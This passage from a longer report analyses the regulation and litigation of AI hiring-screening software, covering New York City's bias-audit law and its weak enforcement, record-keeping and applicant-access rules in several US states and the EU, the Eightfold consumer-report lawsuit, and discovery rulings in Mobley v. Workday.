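### When an employer publishes nothing

In an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

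The researchers couldn't establish that any of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be waiting for an auditor. It may have an audit and be hiding it, or have posted it somewhere the students didn't look. Employers can also send notices by email or post.

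The researchers call this situation null compliance. An outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but can't confirm that it hasn't. The term describes only what the public knows about an employer's compliance.

The 18 reports could therefore reflect low or nearly full compliance, depending on how many employers had a covered tool, which the search can't determine. In the Resume Genius poll, 35% of managers said their companies use AI to screen or rank applicants. If 35% of the 391 employers had a covered tool, only 13% of those 137 employers had posted an audit. If only 5% had one, nearly all of those employers, about 20 in total, had complied.

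Employers have good reasons not to publish their audits. The maximum fine for a single violation is modest next to the cost of a discrimination lawsuit, and a published audit could provide evidence for one. No federal agency has promised leniency to employers that publish. Wright and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, since an employer with a worse result could decide that its tool was exempt. But more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found included a low ratio, which suggests that poor results often don't prevent publication.

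### How the city handled complaints

Only someone with the power to demand information can find out which employers are breaking the law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded in December 2025 that this approach was ineffective.

Timko and Schmidt detail the Comptroller's findings for July 2023 to June 2025 in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and did the audits for a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these complaints never reached the department. The helpline often sent callers to the wrong agency, and it told one caller to complain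 to the employer accused of breaking the law. Helpline staff recorded few of the calls as complaints about hiring software.

Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two real complaints. Applicants rarely know that they have anything to report, so poor call handling can't be the whole explanation. The city asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, but when an employer illegally gives no notice, applicants don't know that it uses a tool.

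The department checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. The city has not confirmed them, and some companies may have had more than one. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

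All 32 companies had published audits. The department had found their names in work by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU. The comparison of 17 with one therefore shows that the city checked published audits poorly, but it provides no evidence about employers that had published none.

In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't very reassuring because it had hardly looked for any. It blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, proper tracking and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations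 the Comptroller had identified.

### What changed in 2026

The city now seems more willing to enforce the law, but the law's requirements appear to be the same. In summer 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still listed the version that took effect in July 2023. The department's general page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment.

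The department has changed more. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, reports that he has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes Levine's strategy, announced in the autumn, of enforcing existing laws. These are signs of intent, but neither account reports a penalty under Local Law 144.

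New legislation has so far done little for applicants. Local Law 25, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change the audit requirement. In May, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office inside the department. According to Hoodline, the office would take complaints through an online portal and recommend enforcement, but could not issue fines. The office would help applicants who suspect a problem, but the city would still need to look for employers that give no notice.

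### The case for the law

Supporters can fairly say that flawed public data is better than none. Before 2023, almost everything outsiders knew about bias in commercial hiring software came from vendors or from audits that vendors had invited. Now anyone can download the data set that Gerchick and colleagues built from the published audits. The published audits also allowed the Comptroller to show how poorly the city was checking them.

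The required figures are also cheap to produce, and the same formulas work for a game, a video interview or a language model. Most of the audits measured gaps using records of real applicants, which neither the pymetrics audit nor the ICO's inspections did. Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues credit the law with creating a market for auditors and a place to experiment with methods.

The law may also have improved software in ways that nobody can see, because a vendor that expects its customers to publish an impact ratio has a reason to fix a low one first. But Wright and colleagues warn that the public record isn't enough to tell whether discrimination has gone up or down, because nobody knows which employers are missing from it.

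Most of the weaknesses could be fixed while keeping the simple formulas. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit with the city in a standard format, that the city keep old versions public, and that auditors explain where their data came from. They also propose that employers register an audit before using a covered tool.

Registration would still let employers decide that their tools aren't covered. The city could close that gap by requiring every employer that uses screening software to declare the software and give a reason for any exemption claimed. The declaration would take a few minutes and would at last give inspectors a list of employers to check.

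## Records employers must keep and files applicants can demand

An inspector who knows which employers use screening software still depends on the records those employers have kept. Software can score a million applications without anyone saving the scores. California already requires employers to keep most of this data for four years. Colorado's looser rules start in January 2027, and the European Union's more detailed rules may not apply to hiring until the end of that year.

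### What it takes to reconstruct a rejection

Suppose a woman who applied for a shop job asks a year later why the employer rejected her. A full answer would take most of these records:

| Record | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| The application, as uploaded and as parsed | Whether the software misread it |
| The version of the model and its prompt | Whether the vendor has since changed the scoring |
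| The job posting and the employer's settings that day | Whether a rule the employer wrote caused the rejection |
| Her score, label and rank at the time | How close she came to being read |
| What the recruiter saw, opened and did | Whether a person considered her |
| Applicants' race, sex and age, stored separately | Whether her group passes less often |

The records need dates because Workday updates its match labels every hour, so the label on an application today may not be the one the recruiter saw. Workday's routing system acts on the first rule an applicant meets, so the order of the rules can decide the result.

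Recording the model's version may not be enough to repeat the test. A vendor that rents a language model from another company can't run an old version once that company retires it. The saved score and explanation would then be the best evidence left.

Federal rules require most US employers to keep applications and other hiring records for one year, or longer if someone files a discrimination charge. These rules offer weak protection because they cover only records that the employer made anyway, and don't require the system to save its scores in the first place.

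### Which laws require which records

California's employment regulations have applied to automated decisions since 1 October 2025. Colorado's new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The EU's AI Act was due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027, so the Act's duties may not bind employers yet.

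| Record | California | Colorado | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Yes | If needed to show compliance | Not specified |
| Model version | Not specified | Yes for vendors; for employers, if needed | Yes, in the vendor's documentation |
| Settings and criteria | Yes | If needed to show compliance | Not specified |
| Score and rank | Yes | If needed to show compliance | Probably, in the logs |
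| What the recruiter saw and did | The decision, not what she saw | If needed to show compliance | Not specified |
| Race and sex | Yes, collected separately | No | Vendors may use it to correct bias |

None of the three clearly requires a record of what the recruiter looked at. This is a serious gap because employers usually defend a decision by saying that a person made it. Jobindex could report how many candidates its recruiters opened only because its system logged their clicks.

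### California: four years of data

The California Civil Rights Department (2025), which enforces the state's rules, announced that employers must keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years. The previous period was two years, according to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. The law firm Proskauer (2025) says this data includes what applicants provided and what the employer decided. *What are California's Rules for Automated Decision Systems?*, a guide from FairNow, which sells AI compliance software, also includes any data used to train or tune the tool for that employer.

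The rules cover any computational process that makes or facilitates a decision, so a simple knock-out question probably counts, although it would fall outside New York City's audit law. They also treat a company hired to screen applicants as an employer, which could matter a great deal if the vendor rather than its customer holds the scores. The state's employment regulations separately require employers to record each applicant's race, sex and national origin on a form that can be detached from the application.

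California does not require a bias audit. But if someone alleges discrimination, the employer's testing, or lack of it, can count as evidence. The regulation mentions how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and what the employer did about the findings. An employer that found a gap and fixed it would have something to show a court, while one that found a gap and ignored it might have been better off not looking. New York City's law works almost the other way round, since it requires a test every year and attaches no consequence to the result. (Lawyers may be able to keep some tests confidential, which weakens California's incentive.)

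From January 2027, separate privacy regulations will also give Californians a right to opt out when software replaces human decision-making, though employers can claim exceptions.

### Colorado, Illinois and Connecticut

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026), the replacement drops the original's requirements for risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments and focuses on notice and disclosure.

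The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a lot of applicant screening. It applies when software's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result, and it lists ranking and scoring as ways output can affect the result. An employer that reads only the 40 highest-ranked of 500 applications would struggle to argue that the ranking was just a sorting aid.

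Vendors must tell employers the software's known limitations and the categories of data they trained it on. They must also keep version numbers and change logs for three years. Employers must keep whatever is "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years after each decision. That wording is loose enough that an employer might delete the scores and argue that keeping a copy of its notices was enough.

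Rejected applicants get more from the Colorado law than auditors do. Within 30 days the employer must describe the decision and the software's part in it, and explain how to find out the product's name, its version and the sources of the data it used. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct factual errors and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can't make the employer correct the score. If the software missed her licence, she can get the licence added, but she then needs the human reviewer to overrule the old score.

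As written, the law is strict about who that reviewer is and what they do. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. Experiments on reviewers suggest that the last requirement is hard to meet and even harder to prove. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant who never gets her notice can't sue over it.

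Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups. Employers must also give notice, but what the notice must contain is unsettled. The state proposed detailed rules in May 2026 and withdrew them in June. Lawyers also disagree about who must receive the notice. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a duty to tell employees, while Epstein Becker Green describes a duty to tell applicants as well. This difference matters for screening because applicants the software rejects never become employees.

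Connecticut's notice rules for hiring start on 1 October 2027. Employers will have to name the product and explain what personal data it analyses, where the data came from and how the software assesses it. Cunningham and Witt note that legislators dropped a requirement, in earlier versions of the bill, to state the main reasons for a rejection. The law also prevents employers from using the software as a defence to a discrimination claim. That clause took effect in October 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. As in California, courts may consider evidence of bias testing.

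### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The vendor must write technical documentation on the system's design, data, testing and versions, and keep it for ten years after putting the system on the market. The software must log events automatically, and vendors and employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

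The Act specifies what a log must contain only for certain biometric systems, so it doesn't expressly require a hiring system to record each applicant's score. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, so an applicant who asks after a year may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. Employers have a reason to delete it, because EU data protection law forbids them to keep personal data longer than necessary.

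The Act does better on regulators' access. The authorities that enforce it can demand a vendor's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have already exhausted tests based on the other material or found them insufficient. This order is sensible because finding a gap between groups rarely requires source code.

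Employers must assign people with the competence and authority to oversee the software, and vendors must design it so that those people can disregard or reverse its output. But vendors of hiring software generally certify their own compliance, with no outside auditor, so the public will have to trust that the documentation is accurate until a regulator asks to see it.

### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

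Discrimination law gives rejected applicants no general right to see their files. Two Californian job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are seeking that right under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. On 20 January 2026 they sued Eightfold, a vendor whose software gives applicants a "Match Score" from 0 to 5. They claim that the score is a consumer report under the Act and that Eightfold is therefore a consumer reporting agency. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out that they don't claim the score is biased.

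The complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* relies on the Act's broad definitions. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply consumer reports to others. A consumer report is any communication by such an agency that bears on, among other things, a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, and that is used to help decide whether that person gets credit, insurance or a job.

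The plaintiffs say that Eightfold does both. By their account, it combines the application with the employer's data and with material from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. It compares the applicant's skills and past job titles with the vacancy, and compares her with people who have done well in the role. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes then turns these comparisons into a score, which employers use to rank applicants.

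If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would have to tell each applicant in a separate document that it was obtaining a report on her, and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it would have to send her a copy and give her a chance to dispute it. In Colorado, an applicant will hear about the software's role up to 30 days after the decision, when someone else may already have the job. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, says she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got neither an interview nor a report.

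Even if an applicant wins, she might not see every score, because the Act's general right to see one's file has an exception for "risk scores or predictors". She might therefore have to rely on the employer's separate duty to give her the report before rejecting her.

Eightfold disputes both the facts and the law. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the company told the press that it does not "scrape social media and the like" and that it uses data that applicants share intentionally or customers provide. In its motion to dismiss, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses applicants' information for an employer's internal use. Eightfold describes the score as a match with one particular job, not a stand-alone rating of a person, which helps this argument.

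The question about scraping may matter less than it appears to. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the Act, advised that a vendor could be covered if it generates scores using data from any source other than the employer receiving them, including its other customers. On that reading, pooling data across employers could be enough, even without scraping. Eightfold could reply that learning from other people's applications differs from reporting on a particular applicant, which seems a reasonable distinction. The Trump administration withdrew the advice in 2025, so the court will have to interpret the statute without it.

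The case moved to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled as of Epstein Becker Green's September review. A denial would let the plaintiffs demand documents about where the data comes from, but it would not settle whether the scores are consumer reports.

The industry is alarmed by the potential damages. The federal Act sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of a million applicants would be owed at least $100 million. California's equivalent law sets a minimum of $10,000 in individual suits but not in class actions. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues against applying the Act to this kind of software. One difficulty with the plaintiffs' theory is that it could cover much ordinary recruitment software, which also assembles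 and evaluates information about people.

### What Europeans can ask for

Europeans already have a right of access under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which it must normally provide within a month, and they can have mistakes corrected. Personal data is usually understood to include a score attached to someone's name.

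An applicant has stronger rights if software made the decision alone and the decision affected her significantly. Such decisions are lawful only in limited circumstances, and she can usually insist on human intervention and contest the result. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An employer can try to avoid these duties by saying that a recruiter decided. That became harder in December 2023, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A recruiter who rejects everyone ranked below 40 without reading their applications seems to be relying heavily on the score, although the case wasn't about hiring.

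The court explained what "meaningful information" means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complicated formula isn't enough, because she would be unlikely to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much the outcome would have changed if her personal data had been different.

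This is close to a matched-application test with a single applicant. A vendor could tell a rejected applicant that she scored 2.5 and would have scored 3.5 with two more years of experience. If she suspects age discrimination, she would want to know how a different graduation date would have changed her score. But the judgment doesn't clearly entitle her to choose the comparison, and a vendor is unlikely to volunteer one that makes it look bad.

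Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The court ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation just by calling the information secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. National law can't automatically exempt all trade secrets from disclosure.

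The AI Act will also give applicants a right to an explanation of the software's role when an employer bases a decision on its output and the decision significantly harms them. The right applies even if the software didn't decide alone, so it should help applicants whose employers involved a recruiter.

### What one person's file can show

An applicant's file is good evidence of individual mistakes. She can see at once that the software has missed a degree, attached someone else's work history or marked her as unwilling to relocate. If the file includes her score and the cut-off, she can also see whether the mistake could have changed the outcome. Auditors would need far longer to find such errors, because they don't know her career.

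Applicants would find it almost impossible to see a gap between groups this way, even if they compared files. In the earlier example, 180 of 600 applicants under 40 pass, as do 84 of 400 older applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.70. If all the rejected applicants obtained their files and pooled them, they would have 420 from younger people and 316 from older ones. Older people would account for 43% of the files, which doesn't look alarming when they make up 40% of all applicants. The gap becomes obvious only to someone who also knows how many people in each age group applied or passed.

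In practice, a pool of requested files would be much smaller and less representative, since people who suspect discrimination are more likely to request theirs. Individual access therefore can't replace an audit of outcome data, but it can give a lawyer the product's name and version and the score the employer used. That is a much better starting point for a lawsuit than a standard rejection email.

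### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Until recently, an applicant who suspected discrimination but had no evidence could hope that the EEOC would investigate. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that in April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then stopped investigating disparate-impact claims. According to Epstein Becker Green, Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that AI tools with "inherent biases" were becoming more common in employment.

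On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. On this argument, an employer that can be liable for unequal results regardless of intent has a reason to hire by race to avoid them. That risk is real, and some employers may well have hired this way.

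The DOJ opinion letter would keep disparate impact only as a way "to smoke out intentional discrimination", according to the Center for Workplace Compliance's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026). An employer would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. Screening software would rarely fail that test, because processing thousands of applications is a valid purpose. A test of intent is also especially poorly suited to this software, because a model trained on past hiring decisions can disadvantage a group without anyone at the vendor or the employer intending it.

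The opinion does not change the statute. A lawyer quoted by SHRM said in June that private plaintiffs could still bring these claims and that the Uniform Guidelines remained in place. Crowell & Moring expects defendants to start using the Justice Department's arguments in court. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 17 September, attorneys general from 14 states jointly declared that disparate-impact liability remains valid under state and federal law.

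States can fill only part of the gap. Illinois explicitly prohibits discriminatory effects, but Texas, whose AI law also took effect in January 2026, requires proof of intent. Applicants' protection now depends more on where they live, or perhaps on where the vendor is based. In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case held that California law may apply to screening for jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

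Private plaintiffs also start with less information than the EEOC did. The agency can demand an employer's records while it investigates, but a plaintiff must usually persuade a judge that her claim is plausible before she can demand anything. She therefore needs notices and files more than the agency did, as well as laws that stop the employer from deleting its data in the meantime. Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would make evidence harder to get, because they also include instructions for employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each sex and racial group.

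### Employers' objections

Colorado's legislature partly agreed with employers' complaints about cost. Its new act drops the broad risk-management and assessment duties that businesses had criticised in the original, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM (2026). At federal level, studies to prove that a hiring test is job-related have long made testing expensive and hard to defend, according to National Law Review.

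Storage is a small part of the cost. If Google kept one megabyte for each of the 3 million applications it received in 2024, it would need about 3 terabytes a year, and four years' worth would fit on one large hard drive. The expensive parts are changing the software to record what recruiters saw, answering requests, and paying lawyers to decide what to disclose. A small employer relies on its vendor to change the software. It would make sense to put most recording duties on vendors, which can build the feature once for thousands of customers.

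The complaint that state rules conflict is only partly convincing, because many of the rules overlap. The notices in Connecticut's law and in Illinois's withdrawn draft both cover the product, its purpose and the kinds of data it uses, so one careful notice could probably satisfy several states. An employer in Texas can also meet Illinois's stricter standard without breaking Texas law.

A more serious conflict is between the states and the federal government. An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.7 has good reason under Illinois law to change its software, but if it adjusts scores by race, it risks a federal claim of intentional discrimination. Looking for a better model or dropping a requirement that doesn't predict performance is safer, though an employer may reasonably worry that a hostile federal agency would treat even that as discrimination.

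Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping these records. An employer that receives a million applications a year will hold about 4 million under California's four-year rule, compared with 1 million under a one-year rule. Most of the applicants never worked there, and a leak could reveal their work history, their race and that they were looking for another job. Employers can reduce the risk by storing demographic data separately, replacing names with codes and limiting who can link the data to individual applicants.

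Employers could store even less by keeping only a random sample of files, which would be enough for many audits. But a sample doesn't help an applicant whose file the employer has deleted. If applicants are to have a right to see and challenge their scores, employers have to keep every applicant's file at least until the deadline for a claim has passed.

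## What court discovery has produced in Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit is the most powerful way for applicants to obtain records. In discovery, each side of a US case can demand documents, data and testimony from the other and from third parties, and a judge can overrule a refusal. Discovery in *Mobley v. Workday* has gone further than in most lawsuits over hiring software. But after almost four years, the plaintiffs don't have Workday's bias tests, and a judge has ruled that Workday doesn't have to hand over its customers' records of applicants. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

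Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. BIN 1340 reports that his résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have signalled his race to the software. It is unclear whether such a signal would help or hurt an applicant. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured applicants with ties to Morehouse, but their experiment didn't involve Workday's software.

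### Suing a vendor as an employer's agent

Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, so it could not have refused to hire him. Its customers were the employers, and suing them separately would have meant many lawsuits, each about one or two applications. Federal discrimination laws offer a way around this because they count an employer's agent as an employer. In July 2024, the court held that the lawsuit adequately alleged that Workday was its customers' agent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools*.

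Judge Rita Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated to Workday's tools the job of rejecting applicants, which employers traditionally do themselves. Paying a recruiter to weed out applicants would delegate the same job. The theory doesn't cover software that only applies the employer's own rules.

The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true, and the evidence may show otherwise. How much an employer has delegated depends on how far its recruiters rely on the software's labels, so Workday now argues that a court could decide only job by job whether the company acted as an employer's agent. This is a serious argument, because employers do use the labels differently. But accepting it would make the agency theory nearly useless to applicants, who can't see how a particular recruiter used a label.

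Judge Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, leaving the claim of disparate impact. The EEOC backed Mobley early in the case, before the federal government turned against disparate-impact claims.

Later rulings on the complaint have changed the case little. Bussing, an employment lawyer, sums up a March 2026 order in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* as "not much, carry on". Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports Judge Lin's June 2026 ruling that Workday must also face claims under California law. She let the plaintiffs argue that the software picks up on disability through proxies, meaning details that tend to go with it. But she struck out a new theory that treated Workday as a direct employer because, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's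 Motion* explains, the plaintiffs had gone beyond the changes she had allowed. The federal claims therefore still depend on treating Workday as the employers' agent.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs have to show three things, and the evidence for each is in different hands:

| What the plaintiffs must show | Evidence that would help | Who has it |
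|---|---|---|
| A significant disparity | Scores and pass rates by age, race, sex and disability | Employers own the records, and Workday stores them |
| A specific practice | Which feature scored which applications | Workday can see who switched a feature on, but the scores belong to employers |
| A causal link | How outcomes changed because of the feature | Someone would have to combine the records above |

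The plaintiffs don't have to show at this first step that they were qualified for the jobs. The injury they claim is losing the chance to compete on equal terms, so an applicant who would have been rejected anyway can still ask the court to stop the practice, provided she intends to apply through Workday again. Her qualifications could matter if she wants damages. A court could therefore decide whether the software discriminates before deciding who lost money because of it.

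### One policy across many employers

The age claim was the first to advance. Federal age discrimination law lets people sue together as a "collective", but each person has to opt in, so potential plaintiffs must be told about the case. On 16 May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar at this stage is low. Approval only leads to a notice to potential plaintiffs, and the judge examines the evidence more closely once discovery is further along.

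Workday wanted a sliding scale under which plaintiffs would need more evidence the further discovery had progressed. Judge Lin refused, partly because a company could then withhold important documents until after it had won the ruling. Workday had submitted little evidence, only excerpts from depositions, four written answers and one declaration.

Workday also argued that the applicants had no policy in common, because each employer chooses which AI features to use and the effects may vary with its workforce. Judge Lin replied that the collective includes only people whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened, which excludes applicants to employers that left the features off. For its members, the common policy is the recommendation system itself. She compared the case with one against Costco, which wanted to examine promotions region by region because some regions showed no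 gap. The court in that case was not persuaded, partly because Costco's promotion practices came from top management.

This reasoning lets applicants sue together, but a figure combined across employers can make their case look weaker than it is, because it can hide a large gap at some of them. The plaintiffs would benefit from also analysing each employer separately, as Bommasani and colleagues did with positions at pymetrics.

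(Pymetrics appears in this case as well. The complaint alleges that its technology works through a Workday feature called Assessment Connector, which learns employers' preferences. Workday's lawyers told the judge that the connector is only a bridge to other companies' AI, but they offered no evidence for this.)

Workday argued that the collective had no members because Workday makes no recommendations. Judge Lin cited Workday's website, which advertised "equitable, AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". She ruled that an applicant belongs to the collective if Workday's AI assessed her application, the result was anything other than a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected her automatically.

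Workday also warned that a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Judge Lin wrote, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." If it were, the more people a vendor's software affected, the safer the vendor would be from lawsuits. Judge Lin added that Workday's estimate did not account for the limits on who could join.

Finally, Workday said that its contracts barred it from looking at applicants' data and that it had no way to tell their ages. Judge Lin thought it could probably get what it needed. Workday hosts the data, can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up an applicant's match score. The contracts also make an exception for court orders. She suggested estimating age from graduation years, as another court had done in a case against Google. These findings looked very promising for the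 plaintiffs, but a year later they proved much less useful.

### Finding the applicants

Workday bought HiredScore, another maker of screening software, in 2024, and wanted to leave out people whom only HiredScore's technology had screened. Judge Lin refused in the District Court's *Order Re Hiredscore Dispute* (2025), which Law360 reported the next day. Workday then had to list employers that had used HiredScore's Spotlight, the grading feature, or Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters, as well as those that had used Workday's own Candidate Skills Match. HR Dive reported in August 2025 that the list would go to an outside administrator.

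Under the plan, applicants would name every employer they had applied to through Workday, and the administrator would check those names against the list. Applicants could also consent to the employers releasing their files. More than 15,000 people have joined.

Matching names to a list of employers is a crude test, because an employer may have switched a feature on after someone applied, or used it for only some jobs. Workday now argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. That may well be true, but the best evidence would be the scores themselves, which Workday stores and the applicants have never seen.

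The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of the delay that followed. Their request for a class action was due on 16 January 2026, and a week beforehand they asked for another six months. In the District Court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel for the past seven months". Workday had given them a customer list on 7 October 2025, but they had not subpoenaed any third party, although they had repeatedly called third-party evidence central. They appeared not to have downloaded whole volumes of documents until months after Workday produced them. They had also asked the court to make Workday produce customer data and bias tests, but never filed the extra arguments that the judge handling discovery had requested.

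Workday was partly responsible for the delay because it was still producing documents. Some of the work also had to wait for the plan to notify applicants, which was not final until December. Judge Lin cancelled the deadline, told the lawyers to explain how they would avoid further delays, and suggested that they bring in another firm. Discovery does little for plaintiffs whose lawyers lack the time or money to pursue it, and a case that could involve hundreds of millions of people requires a lot of both.

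### Bias tests made for lawyers

The most important ruling on evidence came on 29 May 2026 from Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles the discovery disputes. The plaintiffs wanted the data, code and results from Workday's own bias tests, but she ruled that attorney-client privilege protects all three. This privilege keeps communications between a client and its lawyers confidential when they are made for the purpose of legal advice.

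The plaintiffs argued that privilege covers communications, not facts, and that test code is an engineering product. They said that "parking an attorney on a datafile" doesn't make technical work privileged. The fullest account of the dispute is *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers. It explains that Judge Beeler accepted the general principle but applied it differently than the plaintiffs did. Raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about which data to include, how to organise it and which groups to compare can be, because they may reveal which legal risks the lawyer was considering.

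A lawyer's instruction to run the tests would not have been enough on its own. In a detailed declaration, Workday's in-house lawyer said that the company's lawyers had curated the test data, that the overall purpose was legal advice and that Workday had not submitted the results to any regulator. Workday had also restricted access to people who needed the material for that advice.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", failing to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024, and showing 2023 test data for Spotlight to an outside auditor. Judge Beeler disagreed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report her view that mentioning outside the lawsuit that tests exist does not waive the privilege. Workday might waive it, however, by arguing in its defense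 that the tests had found no bias.

On 24 June Judge Lin left the decision in place, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law".

The best argument for this rule is that companies test more honestly when the results can't be used against them. A vendor that expects to hand every bad result to the next plaintiff may choose not to test, or may run only tests it expects to pass. If the results are privileged, the vendor's lawyers can search for the worst gap, and the vendor can fix it before the software rejects more people.

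But outsiders can't check whether the company fixed anything. It can tell customers that it tests for bias without disclosing the results. It could even test features privately first, then commission public audits only of those that passed. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulatory compliance, which is sensible for a client but would make it easy to choose audits this way.

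The privilege has a drawback for the company. California courts may count bias testing in an employer's favour, but an employer that relies on the results there will probably have to disclose the data behind them. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) also warns that a plaintiff or an agency may be able to infer adverse impact if an employer fails to keep data on it.

A reasonable compromise would be to protect the lawyers' analysis but require vendors to report a fixed set of selection rates for each feature and group. The law would specify the formula and which applicants to count, as New York City's does, so the figures would not reveal the lawyers' thinking. Companies could still investigate further in private.

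### Whose data is it?

Judge Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. With that data, the plaintiffs could have run their own tests, and the privilege ruling would have mattered less.

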